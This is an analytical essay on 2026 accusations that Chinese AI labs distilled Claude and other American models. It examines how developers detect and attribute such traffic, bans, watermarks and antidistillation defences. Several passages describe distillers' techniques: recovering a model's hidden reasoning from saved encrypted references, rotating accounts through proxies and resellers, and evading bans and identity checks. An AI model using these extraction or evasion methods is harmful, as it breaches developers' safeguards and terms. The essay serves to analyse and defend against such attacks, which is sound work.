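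Lambert estimates that distillation gains a lab "a few months on a specific domain". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If Lambert is right, losing access to Claude could nearly double a Chinese lab's lag in an area such as agentic coding, at least for a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* predicts that the setback would be temporary and would affect independent labs most, since large technology companies have other sources of data. Distillation would then matter more to Moonshot or MiniMax than to Alibaba, which accounts for most of the exchanges.

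## How developers detect and attribute the traffic

Every count of exchanges depends on how well a developer can separate a distiller's requests from other traffic (detection) and identify who sent them (attribution). A developer can correctly identify a group of accounts as abusive and still blame the wrong company.

### Signs of a campaign

The most obvious sign is repetition. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, with hundreds of accounts sending slightly different versions of the same request. A developer can find such prompts by removing the parts that vary, such as the name of a dataset, and counting how many accounts send the remaining text. But popular software produces the same pattern. A coding assistant may put identical instructions at the top of every request from thousands of unrelated users, so the developer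 also has to know which templates come from ordinary products.

Timing can show that accounts belong together even when their prompts differ. If an ordinary account is silent in half of all ten-minute periods, the chance that 40 unrelated accounts are all silent in a given period is $0.5^{40}$, or less than one in a trillion. If all 40 stop at once because the script running them has crashed, the developer has good reason to group them. A cloud outage or nightfall in a shared time zone would also silence unrelated customers together, so the developer has to compare the 40 with all other accounts at that moment. Anthropic reported coordinated timing only for DeepSeek, along with shared payment methods. Shared payment is harder to attribute to coincidence because strangers rarely pay with the same card, though a reseller may pay for many customers' accounts.

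Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that pick out requests likely to be distillation. Some detect prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", presumably a profile of how an account behaves over time, but has not published what a fingerprint includes.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. One person with a monthly plan usually starts slowly and stops at night, so an account that runs at its limit from the first hour may be shared by a team or used by a script. It may also belong to a programmer who leaves several agents working overnight. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists other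 signs from the same advisory, including similar registration details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

None of these signs is unique to distillation. In its February brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists common distillation methods, such as asking a model to criticise a chain of reasoning or explain how it graded an answer, and acknowledges that people also use all of them for benign reasons.

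### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Anthropic has published no error rates for its detectors. The rates matter a great deal because most customers are innocent. Suppose a developer has 1 million accounts, of which 1% are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

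$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+9{,}900}\approx 48\%.$$

If only 0.1% of accounts were abusive, about 8% of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be abusive. A developer that banned every flagged account would mostly be banning legitimate paying customers.

Linked accounts improve matters considerably. Suppose five accounts share a payment card, so that either all of them are abusive or none is, and the detector flags three. Before any flags, the odds that the group is abusive are 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies the odds by $0.90/0.01=90$, and each account that passes multiplies them by $0.10/0.99\approx 0.101$. The new odds are

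$$\frac{1}{99}\times 90^3\times 0.101^2\approx 75,$$

or 75 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

That result assumes the detector's mistakes on the five accounts are unrelated, which is often untrue. If five analysts at a hospital use the same template to grade a chatbot's answers, the template may trip the detector on all five accounts. The five flags then count as one piece of evidence, and the probability falls back to 48%. A different kind of evidence helps more than repeated flags. If synchronised timing is 20 times as common among abusive accounts as among innocent ones, and does not depend on what the prompts contain, one flag plus synchronised timing gives odds of $90\times 20/99\approx 18$ to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

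Anthropic's method seems to follow this logic. Its September report describes using metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts tied to proxy networks, then trying to trace the activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. An investigator can closely study a few large groups of accounts, but not 18,900 separate ones.

### What points to a particular lab

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors.

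An IP address identifies an internet connection. Proxies hide the lab's own address, so this signal is most useful when someone slips up. For example, an account might connect through a proxy 200 times and from the lab's office once. Infrastructure indicators are traces of shared equipment or services. Anthropic's September report describes a case unrelated to distillation, in which the company traced the logins of an account used for virus research to proxies also used by a banned account farm. That evidence links the account to a supplier but doesn't identify the customer.

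Request metadata is information that accompanies a prompt, such as the time, the account and the software that sent it. Anthropic says this metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic did not say which details matched. A username that also appears on an engineer's public coding page would be fairly strong evidence, but a match on a common surname would be almost no evidence.

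For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. A match is limited evidence because it can happen by chance. If a lab releases a model every three months, and any campaign in the month before a release counts as a match, a third of campaigns would match, whoever ran them. The timing of Xiaomi's traffic is somewhat more specific, because most of it began just as a free trial of the lab's new model was ending.

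| Lab | Disclosure (2026) | Signs that the requests belonged together | Signs of who was behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Identical patterns, coordinated timing, shared payment methods | Metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | February | None specific to this lab | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | February | None specific to this lab | Metadata, infrastructure, product roadmap |
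| Alibaba | September | A fixed prompt in each request, sent through two pools of accounts | None stated |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | September | The same technique for recovering hidden reasoning | Requests from the labs' own customers |
| Zhipu | September | Rotation through 273 accounts, repeated cleaning of captured reasoning | Employees' reasons for changing models |
| Xiaomi | September | Replayed coding sessions | Sessions from users of Xiaomi's models, end of a free trial |
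| SenseTime | September | None stated | Use of Claude to write distillation software and monitor training |

The largest accusation, Anthropic's against Alibaba, is also the least supported in the disclosures. Anthropic describes the pipeline in detail but doesn't explain how it connected the pipeline to Alibaba. The passages of OpenAI's February memo quoted in The News also don't explain how OpenAI linked accounts to DeepSeek employees.

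Anthropic probably also has evidence from what the labs' engineers typed into Claude, though it hardly discusses this source. Some of its September findings would be hard to get from distillation requests alone. For example, Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's software checked incoming requests for certain strings and tagged users who were working through outside coding tools. This check happens on DeepSeek's servers, before anything reaches Claude. Anthropic also knows why Zhipu's employees abandoned one model for another. The simplest explanation is that engineers at these labs used Claude for programming and showed it their code and notes, as SenseTime's allegedly did. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it learned from information shared with Claude that a toxin researcher was part of a state-supported programme.

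If so, the attributions may be much stronger than the published signals suggest. A repository full of a company's internal project names is better evidence than an IP address, but publishing it would be awkward. Anthropic would be releasing a customer's private files and reminding every other customer that it can read theirs.

Other companies' observations can also help. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking data through OpenAI's API. Such an observation is most valuable when the second company reaches its conclusion before hearing the first one's suspicions. Neither Anthropic nor its partners have said in what order they shared their findings in February.

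Unlike the developers, the US agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence for this.

### From coordinated accounts to a trained model

A full accusation of distillation combines four claims: the accounts are coordinated, one party runs them, that party is the named lab, and the lab trained a model on the answers. Uncertainty accumulates along the way. If a developer is 95% sure that the accounts are coordinated, and 90% sure of each later claim given the ones before it, its confidence in the whole accusation should be

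$$0.95\times 0.9^3\approx 69\%.$$

Coordination between accounts is the easiest claim to establish. The shared payments and timing in the DeepSeek case would be enough to show it if they were as clear as Anthropic describes. So would one pool of accounts taking over another pool's work after a ban.

Showing that one party is responsible is harder, because even a single account can have many users. In its work on biological misuse, Anthropic found that one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, including one drafting a grant application on pox viruses. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Alibaba's fixed prompt would help with attribution, since Anthropic could follow it from one account to the next.

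A shared prompt does not prove that the same lab sent the requests, though. Two labs could use the same distillation script. A reseller that sells transcripts would also have a reason to add a prompt asking for written-out reasoning, which would make the transcripts worth more. Anthropic could rule out the reseller explanation by checking whether other customers' requests in the same pools carried the prompt. It may have done so, but it hasn't published the result.

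The evidence that a named lab was responsible is strongest where the lab allegedly relayed its own customers' questions, because a question sent to Moonshot's Kimi should not appear in the logs of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic could test this by sending Moonshot a question containing a unique phrase and checking whether the phrase reached Claude, though it has not said whether it did. A routing service between the customer and Moonshot could in principle have diverted the question instead, but it would have little reason to replace a cheap model with an expensive one. The attribution to Xiaomi is less clear because Xiaomi allegedly replayed saved sessions later, and many of them had come through routing services that could also have kept copies. Anthropic would need other evidence, such as the metadata or the engineers' own code, to show that Xiaomi did the replaying.

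API logs cannot directly show that a lab trained on the answers, because they end when the answer leaves the developer's servers. If one lab collected a million solutions and trained on them, and another collected the same million but then shelved the project, the developer's logs of the two could be identical. Logs that are equally likely in both cases cannot favour either explanation, however many exchanges they contain.

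The form of the requests provides some indirect evidence of their purpose, since people rarely pay for millions of worked solutions in a consistent format without a plan to use them. Anthropic wrote that catching MiniMax's campaign early gave it a view of the process "from data generation through to model launch". But it could see only the requests and, like everyone else, the finished model. Any training in between took place on MiniMax's computers, where Anthropic could not observe it.

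An important exception is a conversation in which an engineer asks Claude to fix a training script that loads a folder of Claude's answers, because the log is evidence about training. SenseTime's use of Claude to launch and monitor training runs could have exposed this kind of evidence. Such a log can confirm that a particular run used the data, but not that the run produced the model the company later released. Otherwise, proof would have to come from the lab's records, its staff or tests on the released model.

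The NSA, CISA and FBI state as fact that several companies trained named models on American models' answers. Intercepted messages or sources inside the companies could support this claim, but the agencies have published no such evidence.

### What else the traffic could be

AI companies routinely test rivals' models, which can take many requests. Twenty benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, with five attempts at every question, come to 100,000 exchanges, or two thirds of DeepSeek's February total. DeepSeek's grading requests could also have been quality checks, so evaluation could account for a good part of that campaign. It does not explain why anyone would ask Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers or write censorship-safe replies. It is also a very poor explanation for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions.

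Ordinary programming is a more serious alternative explanation for MiniMax's traffic. According to the US agencies, its staff used Claude Code on the company's own software. If a hypothetical 300 engineers each made 200 exchanges a day through a coding agent, 20 days a month, they would reach 13 million in about eleven months. Their requests would be for agentic coding and tool use, the two things Anthropic says MiniMax targeted, and they might also switch to a new Claude model within a day. Anthropic said that the prompts in all three campaigns were distinct from normal use. A developer should be able to tell the difference, since engineers return to the same few codebases while a distiller wants thousands of unrelated tasks, but Anthropic published no such comparison for MiniMax. Engineers at MiniMax would still have been breaking the rule against Chinese-owned users, though that is a much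 smaller offence than copying the model.

Some use by accused companies is authorised. The Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) relays a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and Google supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI replied that it bars direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership use its services from permitted places. Traffic from Alibaba is therefore not in itself a sign of abuse for those two developers, who would have to show what Alibaba was doing with their services.

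Contractors make it harder to tell which labs are behind the traffic. If a small data company uses Claude to write 100,000 solutions to programming problems and sells them to three labs, the logs lead only to the company. The developer might miss the labs altogether, or recognise one of them and wrongly attribute all of the traffic to it. Some distillation also comes from university researchers. Toner told the Senate that outside researchers commonly distil major companies' models and that people largely regard this as legitimate, so even a classifier that detected distillation perfectly would flag some graduate students' work.

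These explanations are least convincing for the attempts to recover encrypted reasoning, because evaluators and programmers need the answer rather than the reasoning behind it. Someone who tests thousands of ways to obtain reasoning that the developer has withheld, then repeats the successful ones at scale, almost certainly wants the reasoning as data. It is less clear whether a lab is responsible, since the reasoning would be just as valuable to a data vendor.

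### Bans and identity checks

When developers ban the accounts they attribute to a campaign, the operators come back. Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic banned every associated account in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

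OpenAI's February memo, as quoted in the Taipei Times, describes "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around the company's defences. ASIS International reports a House committee's finding that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after the labs tightened their controls.

The published volumes show no sign that bans reduced distillation overall. Anthropic's September counts are many times its February counts, although better detection would also raise them. Estimating how much money and how many days an operator loses to a ban would be a fairer test, but no developer has published such an estimate.

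Identity checks are meant to raise that cost. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts. It has not said how many accounts failed or how much traffic they generated. Qian reports that agents recruit people to pass the checks in person, which suggests that some resellers now treat verification as a business expense.

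Blocking individual requests has had some success. Most of one lab's 12,000 attempts to extract Claude's reasoning failed, but a distiller needs only a few to succeed, so the proportion blocked is a poor measure of how much reasoning got out. Fable's safeguards are better evidence that blocking works, because they led Zhipu to turn to other models. Restricting access also seems to work. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil the Mythos models that it keeps from the general public, but the restriction leaves those models with very few customers.

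### Making the answers less useful

A developer that cannot keep distillers out can try to give them worse training data. Anthropic, for example, shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The benefit may be modest, given how much student models learned from summaries in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to recover the full traces. It responded with preserved thinking, introduced with Fable 5.1, which prevents new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has published no before-and-after figures for either measure.

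The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld's summary, a model might reason less deeply, take a different correct route to the answer or vary its style. The developer would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who noticed the change could work around it. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which assumes that developers can distinguish these users from distillers.

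False positives matter more here than they do for bans, because customers who silently get worse answers may never find out and complain. With the detector in the example above, 52% of the accounts getting altered answers would belong to innocent customers. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user might now wonder whether their answers are being altered, because the agencies have publicly recommended the practice.

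Antidistillation sampling is a more precise version of the idea. At many points in an answer, several tokens would serve the reader equally well, and the developer shifts the odds towards the ones that would teach a student model badly:

$$q(v)\propto p_T(v)\,e^{\lambda d(v)}$$

Here $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's usual probability for token $v$, and $d(v)$ is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model behaves normally. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and $\lambda d(v)$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, their probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27. Over thousands of tokens, such shifts can make a reasoning trace poor training data while leaving it readable.

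Setting antidistillation sampling high also makes the teacher model's answers worse, so the developer has to decide how much quality to give up. It must also estimate the harm to the distiller's model using a student model of its own, since it cannot see the distiller's. In February Anthropic said it was developing model-level safeguards that would make outputs less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers. It did not say whether they use antidistillation sampling, and no developer has reported using the method on real traffic.

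### Sharing information between companies

A distillation campaign can look harmless to each company whose models it uses. Zhipu allegedly had another lab's model solve hacking challenges and had Claude grade the answers. The other lab would have seen a customer solving security exercises, and Anthropic would have seen a customer grading the answers. Together, the two companies could recognise a process for making training data.

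Rival developers exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats, including potential threat actors and technical indicators of an attack, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the three companies now use the Forum to detect distillation.

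The results of this information sharing are hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have successfully shared information and that this has supported their efforts to make models safer. But the Forum has not published an example of one member's warning helping another detect a distillation campaign. Antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other, and the Forum says its system ensures they comply.

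The agencies want the exchange to include cloud platforms and the aggregators that route requests between models. That makes sense, because an aggregator may see the customer when the developer sees only the aggregator. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not say who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. Wider sharing would also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly flags a university's accounts for distillation and four others act on the warning, the university loses access to all five companies' models.

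## What outsiders can check

The companies that made these accusations have kept the logs behind them. Outsiders can still compare the published details with what investigators normally release about a cyberattack, and they can test the accused labs' models, many of which anyone can download.

### What the developers published and withheld

| Disclosure (2026) | Published | Withheld | Confidence in the attribution |
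|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Over 100,000 prompts, one quoted instruction | Number of accounts, dates, country of origin | Accuses no lab |
| Anthropic, February | Exchanges for each lab, total accounts, one approximate prompt | Logs, account details, dates of the campaigns | "High confidence" |
| Anthropic, September | Exchanges and periods for five labs, some account totals, a small sample of extraction techniques | Logs, account details, the name of MiniMax's alleged shell company | "High confidence" |
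| OpenAI, September | Extraction method, dates, counts of prompts and users | Technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, Moonshot's share of the activity | An "assessment" |

Anthropic has not published its counting rules or error rates, and the other two companies don't appear to have published error rates either. Anthropic wrote at the end of its February post that it wanted "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it mostly published conclusions. Readers cannot recalculate any of the totals or check that any exchange came from DeepSeek.

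Even Anthropic's own figures are hard to reconcile because it hasn't explained how it counts accounts. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. The September report covers a longer period but describes a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size. Both could be right if the second pool was very large, or if the June figure included thousands of short-lived replacement accounts. Anthropic could probably resolve the discrepancy with one sentence on its counting method.

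Johnson reports that OpenAI's September figures, 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, cover only 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" but did not say how large it was, so Moonshot's share could be a few hundred users or nearly all of them. OpenAI declined to give CyberScoop more detail "for security reasons".

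Security firms often publish much more. The usual model is the 2013 report in which the American firm Mandiant attributed years of hacking to a unit of the Chinese army. Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names, IP addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. Other companies could search their own records for these indicators, and rival analysts could look for mistakes.

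In its September report, Anthropic lists web domains, an IP address, a server address and app package names for the fake dating apps. The chapter on distillation names the labs but gives no address or domain for any of them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that suspects a break-in needs the indicators to search its own network, but a list of bad Claude accounts would mainly help other AI developers and cloud platforms, and Anthropic can send it to them privately. Publishing the list could also expose innocent customers whose credentials were stolen, and publishing the exact prompts would show distillers which wording to avoid. But these reasons don't apply to error rates, or to the name of MiniMax's alleged shell company, which Anthropic withheld. Journalists could use the name to look up the company's owners and test its service.

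### A claim that Moonshot's customers could test

Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot used Claude to answer some customers' requests is unusually easy to check, because the customers received the answers. Many use coding tools that save every session, so if Claude wrote some of those answers, the evidence is on computers that neither Anthropic nor Moonshot controls.

A group of customers could pool 10,000 saved replies and run a classifier that recognises Claude's style. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of Claude's replies and wrongly flags 1% of Kimi's. If Claude wrote 2% of the saved replies, the classifier would flag 278 replies, 180 correctly and 98 wrongly. With no relaying it would flag about 100, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 20 or 30. The group could therefore be very sure that something other than Kimi had written some of the replies, though it couldn't be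 sure about any single one.

The comparison needs a control because a Kimi model trained on Claude's text might sound like Claude. Kimi's weights are public, so the group could run the same model on its own machines, send it the same requests and measure how often the classifier flags genuine Kimi replies. It would also have to rule out the routing service as the source of the switch, for example by including customers who connected to Moonshot directly.

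Anthropic could make this test much easier by publishing the dates. It reports ten days of relaying by Moonshot without saying which ten, and says only that DeepSeek's 14 days were in July.

### Testing whether a model resembles its teacher

Outsiders checking an accusation that a lab trained on Claude's answers would naturally look at the finished model. The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. In late 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of distillation, because the web has many conversations in which a chatbot calls itself ChatGPT, and any model trained on enough of them may do the same.

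Writing style gives a better test. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025), a paper from the detection company Copyleaks, describes three classifiers trained to tell apart text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. A text counted as a match only when all three agreed. When tested on models that were not part of the training, the classifiers attributed 74.2% of the texts by DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI and failed to agree on 99.3% of those by Microsoft's phi-4. Copyleaks took this disagreement as a sign that phi-4 was trained independently.

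The phi-4 result shows a weakness in the method. Microsoft trained phi-4 heavily on synthetic text, and its researchers call GPT-4 the model's teacher. A model can therefore learn a great deal from a teacher without its style showing any trace of the teacher. A lab that rewrites the teacher's answers before training, or does a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards, could easily pass this test.

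A positive result is also ambiguous, because it shows only that the two models write alike. The lab may have sent the teacher millions of requests through false accounts, downloaded a public dataset of the teacher's answers, or scraped web pages that people wrote with the teacher's help. DeepSeek has given a version of the last explanation. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

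Researchers could test models from labs that nobody has accused, released around the same time as Qwen 3.7. If those models resemble Claude just as closely, text from the web is the more likely explanation. If Qwen 3.7 resembles Claude Opus 4.6 much more than those models do, and Qwen 3 did not, the case against Alibaba is stronger, though the test would not show how Alibaba got the text.

### Watermarks and planted markers

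A developer can make a stronger test possible by watermarking its text before anyone copies it. One common kind of watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at each position into "green" tokens and the rest, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

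Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that this pattern can survive distillation. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, they fine-tuned student models on another model's watermarked answers, then tested the students for a faint preference for green tokens. They could still detect it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a p-value below $10^{-5}$, meaning that a model with no exposure would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. This test required access to the student's weights, and the accused labs publish the weights of many of their models.

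The calculation is simple. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and the tester scores $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.25$ and 10,000 tokens, chance predicts 2,500 green tokens. A student that produced 2,700 would score

$$z=\frac{200}{\sqrt{1875}}\approx 4.6,$$

which happens by chance about twice in a million tries. The tester has to leave out repeated phrases, which would otherwise count the same piece of luck many times.

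A very small p-value shows that watermarked text reached the student, but not how it got there. Honest customers post Claude's answers online, so a lab that scrapes the web would pick up the watermark too. A developer could use a second key only for accounts it suspects. If that key's pattern then appeared in a released model, accidental scraping would be a poor explanation, since hardly any of that text would have reached the public web. The lab might still have bought the transcripts from a reseller instead of opening the accounts itself. Buying them would match Anthropic's accusation against SenseTime.

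Rewriting text weakens its watermark, but this might not have helped Zhipu. Anthropic says the lab used Claude itself to clean up the extracted reasoning, so if Claude's output carried a watermark, the cleaned text would too.

Planted markers are more specific. Mapmakers used to draw fictitious streets so that they could recognise copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the equivalent by planting invented passages in the training text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Existing methods could not detect medium-length passages repeated 100 times. They could detect longer ones repeated 1,000 times, with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that, given one planted and one unplanted passage, the test would pick the planted one three times in four.

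Those odds are too weak to support an accusation, but a developer could improve them. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than the web-scale text in that experiment, so each marker would make up a larger share of the training data. The developer could also invent 1,000 equally plausible markers, choose one at random and give only that one to a suspect pool of accounts. If the released model then assigned the chosen marker the highest probability of the 1,000, the chance of a coincidence would be 1 in 1,000. Matches on two separate markers would reduce it to 1 in a million.

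The marker should be harmless, such as an odd but valid variable name, because some of the suspected accounts will belong to ordinary programmers. Distillers can filter out the marker if they notice it, so a failure to find it would prove little, as with phi-4.

Anthropic's disclosures include no test of a released model for traces of Claude's output, even to support the claim that Claude's reasoning went into three generations of Qwen. Anthropic may have run such tests and kept the results private, since publishing them could help labs remove the traces. But outsiders could repeat these tests more easily than they could check other evidence, and Anthropic could publish a result for an old model without revealing how it marks text today.

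### Whether officials add evidence

The US government first repeated the companies' accusations publicly in April 2026, in a White House memo by Michael Kratsios. Even Keel News (2026) reports that Kratsios named no company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also said distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That is political language, and the published excerpts include no measurement to support it. The memo came out a few weeks before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. It shows that the White House had adopted the accusation, but it contains nothing new that outsiders can check.

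A State Department cable followed, asking diplomats worldwide to raise the subject with foreign governments. TechRadar reports that it mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three labs Anthropic had accused in February. A foreign official who heard the warning from an American diplomat and then read Anthropic's post might think two independent sources agreed, although the diplomat's information probably came from Anthropic. Testimony to Congress that cites the companies' own documents, as Mahmood's did, can create the same impression.

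In July, US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on stolen American technology. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, because a lab can invent a better architecture and also train it on the outputs of another lab's model.

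The September advisory contains claims that no company had made in public, such as the accusation against StepFun. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published an account of Zhipu's attack on another American lab but didn't name the model. If it was GPT-5.5, the two accounts would be consistent.

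The two accounts may not be independent, however. The agencies do not say how they learned about Zhipu, which could have been from Anthropic, from OpenAI or from their own surveillance. Only surveillance would add new evidence, since a summary of the companies' private reports would repeat what they had already reported.

The best corroboration so far is for a technique. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reference to Claude's reasoning from one conversation, then got Claude to turn it back into text in another. Twenty days later, OpenAI described essentially the same trick being used against its own models. Johnson adds that outside researchers had reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. Because those researchers didn't need anyone's logs to find it, outsiders can be fairly confident that the method worked. They can be much less confident about who used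 it, since they still have only the two companies' word for that.

The Reuters review of Chinese papers, patents and job advertisements is more independent, because Chinese authors wrote them for their own purposes. A paper that lists a GPT model as the source of its training data is close to an admission. These documents can show that the practice exists, but they are unlikely to confirm a figure like 151 million exchanges.

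### Courts and sanctions

As of early December 2026, it appears that the accusations have not reached a court, the US has not sanctioned anyone over them, and no outside auditor has examined the logs.

A lawsuit would be the most useful of these for an outsider. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a developer would have to support its figures and a lab would have to answer questions about its training data. That may be one reason no developer has sued. The developer would have to show its detection methods to the defendant's experts, and a company in Beijing or Shanghai might not hand over anything in return.

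Sanctions would be less informative. Just Security published a proposal for escalating penalties, including placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The government can list a company without publishing its evidence, so outsiders would learn that officials were persuaded but not why. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by Lawfare, doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plans would frighten the Chinese labs.

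### What the accused labs have answered

Reporters who asked the labs for comment mostly got no reply before publication. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters about OpenAI's February memo, according to The News. Alibaba had not answered China's Global Times when Chen and Zhang published their story in June. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop about Kimi K3 in July. Companies often say nothing on a lawyer's advice, so failing to reply by a newspaper's deadline is not an admission.

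DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper, when its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This directly denies part of what American officials and companies say about R1, but it does not cover later models or the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The denial is as hard to check as the accusation, because DeepSeek has not released the training data.

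The Chinese government has said more. Its embassy in Washington denied the accusations in the spring, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reports. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry said the American agencies' claims lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened countermeasures if the US tries to restrict Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. None of these statements addresses a particular account, date or dataset.

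In China, the accusation about customers' data may harm the labs more than the one about Claude. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with Anthropic's claim that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot relayed internal code and live passwords that an engineer had entered while building a system for a state-owned enterprise. Chinese regulators have more power to check this claim than anyone in the US, because they could demand Moonshot's records of where it sent the engineer's requests. They may not want to publish what they find.

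### What the developers stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit if people believed their claims. They compete with Chinese labs that give away models Johnson describes as good enough for many users. An accusation of theft can deter cautious customers from using those models and support calls for restrictions. It also strengthens Anthropic's case for export controls.

Tian Feng, an expert quoted by Chen and Zhang, called the Alibaba accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He is the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He also complained that Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly, although Anthropic had made the accusation in a letter to legislators.

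*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, registering fake accounts and secretly forwarding customers' data. It adds that evidence given to Congress can reduce a company's value even if it would not hold up in court. The commentary also criticizes the labs' founders, whom its headline calls politically stupid. It is right that the term combines three different things, so outsiders should ask for separate evidence of each.

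Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. After Anthropic's February post, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the New York Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023 for training on its articles. Huxiu's writer complains that strong companies call it fair learning when they need other people's work for training, then forbid others to learn from their output. This is a good argument about what the rules should be, but it doesn't affect whether 24,000 fraudulent accounts existed.

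A motive reduces the weight of an accusation by an amount that can be estimated. Suppose a listener initially thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false. If a company with nothing to gain would make it 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the listener's probability from 50% to 90%. If commercial interest triples the rate of false accusation to 30%, the probability should rise only to 75%, so the accusation is still evidence, but the listener has more reason to ask for the logs.

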